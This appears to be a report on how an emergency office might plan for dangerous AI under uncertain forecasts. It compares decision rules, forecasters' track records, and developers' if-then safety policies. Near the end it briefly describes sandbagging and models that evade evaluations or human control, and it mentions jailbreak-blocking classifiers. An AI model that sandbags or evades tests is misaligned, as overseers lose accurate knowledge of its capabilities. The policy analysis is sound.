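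The same weighting often fails with the worst-case rule. If a planner scores outcomes as positive amounts of welfare, a future with a membership of zero has a weighted score of zero under every plan. That future becomes the worst case, although the planner considers it impossible.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for a future nobody has thought of. The planner can't list the losses in that future but may be willing to say how much they could differ between plans. Suppose the full plan would do best in any such surprise, and up to 60 better than the medium plan. The medium plan's weighted regret then exceeds the full plan's 19 once the surprise has a membership above about 0.32. They present this as a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that a planner should favour options less exposed to unpleasant surprises. It is more precise than most versions because critics can dispute both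 the 60 and the 0.32.

But it isn't clear what a membership of 0.32 means. Degrees of membership can't be checked against events the way a forecaster's probabilities eventually can. Dominitz and Manski say they don't yet know whether real decision-makers will find the idea useful, and plan to find out.

### Ord's warning about regret

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview recorded in July, lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" among 14 common mistakes.

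In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to produce benefits. He would feel terrible if AI transformed the world while the publisher was still typesetting it. He thinks people avoid long projects because they dread feeling like "a chump", and that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding that way. It is better to ask whether the project is worth more on average, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

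Textbooks include Savage's minimax regret rule, but regret in that rule is a difference in payoffs, not the feeling Ord describes. Suppose the book is worth 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, while a quick project is worth 1 either way. The book's largest regret is 1, because if AI arrives early the author would have done better with the quick project. The quick project's largest regret is 9, because if AI arrives late the author would have done better with the book. Minimax regret therefore favors the book, as Ord does. The worst-case rule favors the quick project. Fear of looking foolish leads to the same choice, since people feel the wasted years more sharply than the loss of a book they never wrote.

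Ord's warning does apply to Savage's rule when quick work is especially valuable in the early case. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that quick work often is, partly because few people are working on early arrival and it is easier to see what would help. If the quick project is worth 15 when AI arrives early, the book's largest regret rises to 15 and minimax regret selects the quick project. But at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the book is worth 8 on average and the quick project only 3.8. Someone who believes the 20% would be ignoring good information by using minimax regret.

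Ord and Manski disagree mainly about whether planners have probabilities worth using, and less about regret. Ord has a distribution and recommends using it, while Manski addresses planners who can't credibly state one. A government that hears 10% from a critic and 60% from a developer falls between these cases, because it has some information about the probability but not the distribution that Ord's method requires.

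### Using both numbers

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise for planners in this position. The planner keeps every probability that seems reasonable, works out each plan's highest expected loss across that set, and picks the plan with the lowest result. This is the same as minimizing ordinary expected loss if the set contains only one probability, and the same as the worst-case rule if it contains every probability from 0 to 100%. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, adding or removing a plan never changes how the others rank, so the contractor's decoy would have no effect.

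The compromise favors the party with the highest estimate. All three plans lose more when progress is fast, so the highest expected loss always comes from the highest probability in the set. With a range of 10–60%, the expected losses at 60% are 60.4, 26 and 23, and the full plan wins because its loss is the lowest. The critic's 10% doesn't affect this result, and neither would 1%. Anyone who wants the full plan can therefore secure it by getting one sufficiently high estimate into the set.

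Regret treats the two more equally. At the critic's 10%, the medium plan has the lowest expected loss, 8.5, and the full plan's is 12 higher. At the developer's 60%, the full plan is best and the medium plan's expected loss is only 3 higher. Between 10% and 60%, the medium plan is therefore never more than 3 worse than the best plan, while the full plan can be 12 worse. A minister could point out in a negotiation that the developer would give up little by accepting the medium plan, while the critic would give up much more by accepting the full one.

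The minister could also average the two forecasts equally, which gives 35%. The expected losses are then about 35.7, 17.3 and 21.8, so the medium plan again has the lowest.

An equal average assumes that the two people are equally well informed and that the panel fairly represents the available opinion. The first hardly matters in this case, because the minister would choose the full plan only if the developer got more than 80% of the weight. The second is easier to abuse. Four developers at 60% and one critic at 10% average exactly 50%, and adding a fifth developer would lead the minister to choose the full plan. The minister would be counting one opinion five times if all five developers relied on the same internal evidence.

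Climate scientists have a similar problem, and they often average the results of whichever modelling teams decide to take part, a practice known as "model democracy". Manski warns that one common argument for averaging is weaker than it looks. The argument is that the average forecast has a smaller squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, but this follows from algebra and is not evidence of skill. If fast progress happens, the squared errors are 0.81 for the critic and 0.16 for the developer, which average 0.485, while the 35% forecast has a squared error of 0.4225. If slow progress happens, the 35% forecast's error is again 0.0625 below the average of the two, and the same would be true if both people had picked their numbers at random. In both cases, either the critic or the developer has a smaller error than the 35% forecast.

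Planners also have to choose carefully between averaging experts' dates and averaging their probability distributions. If one expert is sure that a dangerous AI system will arrive in 2028 and another is sure of 2040, averaging the dates gives 2034, a year both consider impossible. Averaging the distributions gives an even chance of 2028 or 2040, which at least keeps the disagreement visible.

### Changing the plans

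With all these methods, planners choose from a fixed list of plans. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), is mostly about improving the list. Analysts test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, usually on a computer. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, revise the plan to handle them, and test it again. Planners don't have to agree on probabilities before they start.

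Suppose analysts at the emergency office test the medium plan against a thousand versions of fast progress, varying how much warning the laboratories give, how quickly a rogue system spreads and where it finds computers. In most of the bad results, the system reaches data centres abroad before the office hears about it, and the office has nobody there to call. The office therefore adds agreements with foreign regulators and the large cloud companies to the plan. These raise its loss under slow progress from 5 to 6, but cut its loss under fast progress from 40 to 28.

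| | Medium | Revised medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Largest regret | 15 | 5 | 19 |
| Expected loss for the critic (10%) | 8.5 | 8.2 | 20.5 |
| Expected loss for the developer (60%) | 26 | 19.2 | 23 |

The critic and the developer now want the same plan, though neither has changed a forecast. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also picks it, and only the worst-case rule still picks the full plan. This agreement is better than the one Mengesha and colleagues found in their pilot, where most of the decision rules gave similar rankings, because here the two sides start from openly different probabilities.

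Robust decision making needs models to run, and climate planners have working models of the atmosphere and the economy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the method to compare policies across several such models without giving each one a probability, and finds that seeking a policy robust to their differences leads to faster emissions cuts. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI emergency unfolds, so a thousand simulated futures may only recombine the same few guesses. Searching them for cases where a plan fails can still expose a missing telephone number or an unstated assumption about warning time, but it can't show how often the revised plan would succeed.

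Someone also has to decide what counts as failure and which conditions to vary. If the analysts never test a case in which the rogue system spreads abroad, they won't find the weakness that case would expose.

Once the analysts know where each plan does well, they can ask how likely fast progress would have to be for a different plan to be better. The revised plan has the lowest expected loss of the four when the chance of fast progress is between about 8% and 82%, so the office doesn't need to know whether the critic's 10% or the developer's 60% is closer to the truth. A critic who put the chance at 2% would still be right to want the light plan, and only evidence about the forecast could change their mind.

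## Whose capability forecasts have been closer

If developers had usually forecast AI progress well and their critics had usually got it wrong, the minister would have a reason to give the developer's 60% more weight than the critic's 10%. Since 2022, people have made enough AI predictions with specific dates to roughly compare the two groups.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared four groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

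Several of the figures come from LEAP, a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Todd joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% a year before then.

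Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

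The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a survey when AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

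Todd attributes his early errors partly to assuming that test scores rise in a straight line. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, but if the score keeps doubling, it reaches 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, so this mistake matters most while scores are low. He also hedged between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and progress stayed on the faster one.

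AI has improved faster than expected even at forecasting. According to a February 2026 summary of LEAP, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting test by 2028. Good Judgment objects that the summary doesn't match the full report. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically level with superforecasters on that test. Similarly, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a separate contest ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but that their lead had fallen from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26, which could easily be luck.

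### Four surprises or one?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have come due. Four were about AI tests, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

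| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

A forecaster deserves more credit for giving a higher probability to something that then happens, and the last column shows how much more. All four results came from the same improvement in language models, so the office can't multiply the ratios as if the results were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four results count as only one, the fair ratio is closer to that of a typical question, a little under 3 to 1. Todd's questions have the same weakness, since a model that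 is better at mathematics also tends to be better at programming and to sell better.

The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists are hopeful about technology in their own fields. The same optimism would have hurt their forecasts of climate technology, which both groups overestimated in the same tournament, the experts by more. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

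Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which improved the programs' scores. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the extended trend. The measured trend is therefore a sensible starting point for the emergency office's central estimate, and anyone who wants to depart from it should have to explain why.

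### Promises that came due

Developers' forecasts with specific dates have a worse record than Todd's summary suggests. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts and had settled five by September. The only correct one was that AI would win gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

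Both verdicts can be right, because the ledger records whether something happened by its deadline, while Todd's rule measures how late it was. A company head whose forecasts are always six months too early misses every deadline, but is more useful to a planner with a two-year lead time than a sceptic whose forecasts are ten years too late. The eleven forecasts were also chosen for their prominence, so they are a poor sample of what developers expect.

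In January 2025, Amodei made a larger forecast, that AI would be smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. That March, Anthropic told the American government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". According to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. As of the start of December 2026, AI has reached that level in mathematics but has not met the broader standard of January 2025. METR and Patel have pointed to gaps in judgement and basic learning abilities. Anthropic's forecast has a few months left to come true, and Amodei's January 2025 forecast has just over a year.

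An official could lengthen the forecast's timeline instead of accepting or rejecting the forecast. If what company leaders predict takes one to three times as long as they say, a forecast of about two years made in January 2025 points to some time between early 2027 and early 2031. The range is rough because it applies a rule drawn from short forecasts to a much longer one. December 2028 still falls well inside it, and even an office that discounts Amodei heavily would have no grounds for ignoring him.

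Published scenarios have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many measurable predictions in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote that scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measured quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. In the scenario, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, though its revenue was slightly above the forecast.

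The grade depended partly on which curve they used. The length of coding tasks that AI could finish progressed at 104% of the pace in a central run of the scenario's model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some slippage was to be expected, because 2027 was the year the authors considered most likely, and their median estimates were later.

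In November the comparison reversed on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR's findings at Anthropic implied a speedup of about 1.7 times, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Forecasts nobody can score yet

The forecasts that matter most to the office are about AI much more capable than today's, and they cannot yet be checked against results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about when AI would reach such a level, which found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

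The review describes a different weakness in each method. Researchers answering surveys have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, though the evidence for this is thin. People who expect the field to succeed may also be more likely to join it. Forecasting websites respond faster to news, but their questions need checkable answers, which usually sets a lower bar than most people have in mind and leads to earlier dates. Some models estimate when developers will be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten or more. Extending a trend relies on real measurements but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

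For several years, forecasts made by all these methods moved to earlier dates. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they were reacting too slowly to new evidence.

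Treating this as a rule would be a mistake. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later. In April 2026, he and his colleagues moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Anyone who had extrapolated from his 2025 revisions would have expected the date to keep moving later.

### From test scores to harm

The emergency office needs to know what AI could do in a criminal's hands or outside its developer's control, while most of the scored questions are about tests and sales. A survey by the AI Digest covered both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and more worried about AI than the public. Half expected machines better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025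 with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
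| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and AI research but well short on cybersecurity, which matters more to the office. The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology. So on the few questions closest to serious harm, even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. But a risk level is a developer's judgement of what a model could help someone do, and it doesn't measure how many attacks occur.

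Success on tests can also overstate how much AI helps with ordinary work. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools in 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later study found that AI sped programmers up by 4% to 20%. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part.

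AI does best where someone can check the answer. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on predictions, found that several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, a year after they all failed the hardest problem. But they had not yet managed to write, from a one-paragraph request, a ten-hour text adventure game as good as one of the author's favourites. A criminal's search for software flaws is more like the olympiad, because an attack either works or fails.

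The period is also short. Progress was rapid throughout these 18 months, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate, though they would have been wrong in a plateau. Language models had also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. This makes pure luck less likely, but both periods are part of one long run of progress in a single technology.

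The choice of questions affects the result considerably. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and his list includes many tests on which AI was already improving. A sceptic could have scored forecasts about robots, self-driving cars or office productivity instead. Marking the forecasts also requires judgement. AI Forecast Ledger marked the prediction that AI agents would enter the workforce in 2025 as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own prediction that AI would "function more like employees" that year as fairly accurate.

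### Who gains from a forecast

People with nothing to sell made lower forecasts than AI developers did, and these were mostly less accurate. Critics often dismiss developers' forecasts because the companies profit from them, but if that explained the forecasts, the lower ones should have been more accurate. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue, where a company has the clearest motive to boast, by almost half. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

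Company leaders' forecasts can be both self-interested and well informed, because leaders know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform and how many chips they have ordered.

A developer's forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most on AI are often those making the boldest claims, so the spending does not independently confirm the claims. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Safety planners therefore have a reason to take developers' forecasts more seriously, because they will have to deal with any dangerous model the spending produces, even if hype drove the spending.

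Companies have an interest in reporting low risk, though, because a high risk level brings costly safeguards and unwelcome attention. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey therefore expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason they guessed too low. A few may have made the same mistake about biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI raised its risk level in all three categories that the survey could score, against its apparent interest.

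OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle the question about that category. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a company that can drop a measurement can avoid an unwelcome result without falsifying it. Developers have also influenced tests of usefulness. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only later. Meta entered a specially tuned model in a popular public ranking and released a different one. These cases are a reason for caution about the score on which forecasters were most wrong, though access to solutions cannot explain how AI solved problems that had no known solution.

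Developers' interests are therefore a better reason to doubt their measurements than their forecast dates. The office should pay for its own danger tests, and keep the questions secret, before it spends much effort estimating how much chief executives exaggerate. Critics have interests too. A professor who has called AI overhyped for years has a reputation to protect, and a safety group may raise more money when people are frightened.

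### How far to move the estimate

The tournament gives a rough idea of how much weight to shift. The minister's equal average of the critic's 10% and the developer's 60% was 35%. If the minister uses the record to weight the developer's forecast over the critic's by 3 to 1, the average rises to 47.5% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%). If the minister treats the four AI results as independent and uses a weighting of 65 to 1, it rises to about 59%.

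The difference matters for the plans in the earlier example because the full plan has a lower expected loss than the original medium plan only when the chance of fast progress is above 50%. A minister who ignored the correlation between the results would choose the full plan because they had counted one surprise four times. The revised medium plan, which includes foreign agreements, is the best choice at all three figures.

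Even 3 to 1 is probably too favorable to the developer, because it comes from comparing AI experts with superforecasters, and these groups are only stand-ins for developers and critics. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results no better than people who expected them later. A central estimate between 35% and 48% seems fair. The critic should raise their estimate noticeably, but the developer's record doesn't justify relying on the developer's estimate alone.

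The record is much less help in judging the worst credible capability. In August 2026 the boldest of the AI Futures Project's models, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If Lifland and colleagues have read METR's findings correctly, the speed-up did reach that level, and an office that had taken the model's 96% quantile as its worst credible case would have seen AI pass it within three months. METR's estimate is imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a forecaster who publishes dozens of such figures will sometimes see an unlikely outcome happen. Still, the office has reason to widen its range as well as move the middle of it.

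In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and the risks they saw for humanity by 2100, so that accuracy doesn't show whose fears to trust. Even a very good forecasting record can't settle whether the office should plan for the 75% quantile or the 99%, because that depends on how much worse it would be to prepare too little than too much.

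## Whether preparations can wait for evidence

The emergency office needs a forecast only for work it has to start before it can see the danger. If it can finish a preparation after the danger becomes visible, it doesn't have to choose between the critic's 10% and the developer's 60%. It can watch for signs of danger and save the money if none appear.

### The lead-time rule

Waiting is safe only when

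warning time > time to notice + time to decide + lead time.

The warning time runs from the moment when a test or an incident could first reveal the danger to the moment when the danger can do serious harm. In between, someone has to run the test and believe the result, ministers have to agree on what to do, and staff have to do it. The times below are invented for illustration:

| Preparation | Noticing | Deciding | Lead time | Total |
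|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | 1 month | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Security upgrade for a data centre | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Legal power to shut down a data centre | 1 month | 6 months | 15 months | 22 months |

If the office gets six months' warning, only the contact list can wait for evidence. The security upgrade would be six months late and the legal power 16 months late. Hiring more lawyers wouldn't make the legal power ready in time, because it takes seven months just to notice the evidence and decide to act.

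The office can get more warning by choosing an earlier trigger. Suppose AI can do serious harm once it can finish software tasks that take a person 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. In November 2026 it could finish tasks of about 40 hours, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On that trend, AI would reach 1,280 hours in May 2028. The upgrade takes 12 months in total, or 3.3 doublings, so the office should start it when AI reaches 1,280 / 2^3.3, or about 130 hours. The same calculation gives a trigger of about 870 hours for the contact list and about 19 hours for the law. AI passed 19 hours in July 2026, so ministers should have started work on the law then.

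If the length doubled only every seven months, the law's trigger would be about 145 hours, and work on the law could wait until roughly December 2027. To choose a trigger, the office therefore still has to estimate how fast AI will get from the trigger to the danger, though this is easier than predicting when AI will become dangerous. If being late is worse than being early, the office should assume fast progress.

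### If-then commitments

AI developers have built their safety policies around if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability in advance (the "if") and the safeguards it will add once a model has that capability (the "then"). It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues write that such commitments "partially escape" the need for prediction.

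Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 for more dangerous models. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's files. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

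Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. A pause solves the lead-time problem for a company's own models, since it gives the company as long as it needs to finish the safeguards, but it doesn't slow other developers.

The early policy also included a sixfold safety buffer, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. At the same time, it doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. Both reasons are sensible, but a buffer provides warning time, and without a number for it, outsiders can't easily check whether the warning would leave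 enough time to complete the preparations.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unclear test

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide what to do when its tests did not clearly show whether a model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards. But it had improved on some related tasks, and the company decided to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need for them.

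That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concludes that the company "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. It also points out that reaching a conclusion from tests takes longer as a model approaches a threshold. Under the lead-time rule, this means the time to notice grows as the warning time runs out.

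Anthropic released the model under ASL-3. To prevent misuse, it ran other AI models, called classifiers, that checked users' questions and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material about biological weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting tricks that reliably get past a model's refusals over a long series of questions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such tricks and planned to block new ones within days or weeks.

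To prevent theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people had to approve access to the model's files. Another control limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the files are very large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft in progress. If a model's files came to two terabytes and the limit were 50 megabits a second (both figures are invented), a thief would need almost four days to copy them out.

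The security standard was explicitly limited to criminals and other attackers without state backing. In the same month, Anthropic had changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this kind of risk.

Anthropic described the classifiers' drawbacks only in general terms. It expected them to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions. It let vetted customers apply for exemptions and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. The decision was fairly easy because the drawbacks were small and reversible, and the classifiers could help prevent a biological attack. The break-even probability was therefore very low, and the company didn't need to know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

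### Nine months without an answer

Further testing did not settle the matter. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy that February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished.

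Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed. It still lacked that proof when it kept them for the relevant models and improved them. The July 2026 version of its policy commits the company to protections at least as strong, so a precaution it had been free to withdraw became the minimum.

The same ambiguity had worse effects outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act too, but it now says that its own uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action across the industry. An unclear test can be enough for a company to adopt a cheap safeguard of its own, but other companies and parliaments rarely accept expensive measures on that basis.

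In version 3, Anthropic also separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to meet the second, more ambitious list alone. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. The company dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

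### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

OpenAI deliberately set an early High threshold for AI that improves AI. It says that the large investments in security and safety research must be well advanced by then to be ready when AI reaches the Critical threshold. This follows the lead-time rule, although OpenAI doesn't state how many months it expects between the two thresholds.

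The thresholds for AI research show how much companies can differ:

| Threshold | What a model or its effects must reach | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Records and monitoring of all important AI development, ambitious security research, and outside review |
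| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | It is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | It is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A sustained doubling of the pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which has the stronger consequence. Even a doubling is hard to establish. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year covered only well-scoped tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capability as a whole, and compares its growth with the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. The company has revised the definition twice since February, in April and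 July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In May 2026, OpenAI published a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, while the older framework covered disasters that cause thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also adds manipulation and loss of control to the risks that OpenAI assesses.

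Much like Anthropic, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when tests could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### A duty to forecast

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further than if-then commitments because its signatories have to estimate dates. Developers can sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define levels of risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions.

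Such an estimate is close to what the emergency office needs. If a company expected to reach the next level in 8 to 14 months, and the office needed 12 months for a security upgrade, the office could see that it should begin. But the public may not see these dates. OpenAI's document is only a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, and a company has commercial reasons not to tell rivals when its next big advance is due. A government outside the EU would probably have to ask for the estimates in confidence.

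Companies required to forecast may still do it badly, and a company that wants to avoid early safeguards can give late dates. But once those dates pass, regulators can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### What a clean test leaves open

OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a "lower-bound" on what a model can do. Suppose the office thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill, and the tests would miss that skill 30% of the time. After a clean result, the chance is still about 7% (0.06 / 0.86). A 7% chance may be low enough to justify delaying an expensive shutdown centre, but it doesn't justify switching off a cheap classifier.

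The errors may not be accidental. A model can perform worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach in 2025 was to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

The problem is worse for loss of control, because the dangerous capability includes the ability to evade the test. In OpenAI's newer framework, a model at the middle of three levels can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of evaluation, and at the top level monitoring can't rule out that the model is evading human control. An office that waited for a clear positive result at those levels might never get one. It should tie its preparations to something that comes earlier and is harder to hide, such as the length of the tasks AI can finish or how much of a laboratory's work it does unsupervised.

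Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to be able to verify and enforce the commitments, and to decide who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold.

### Promises that depend on rivals

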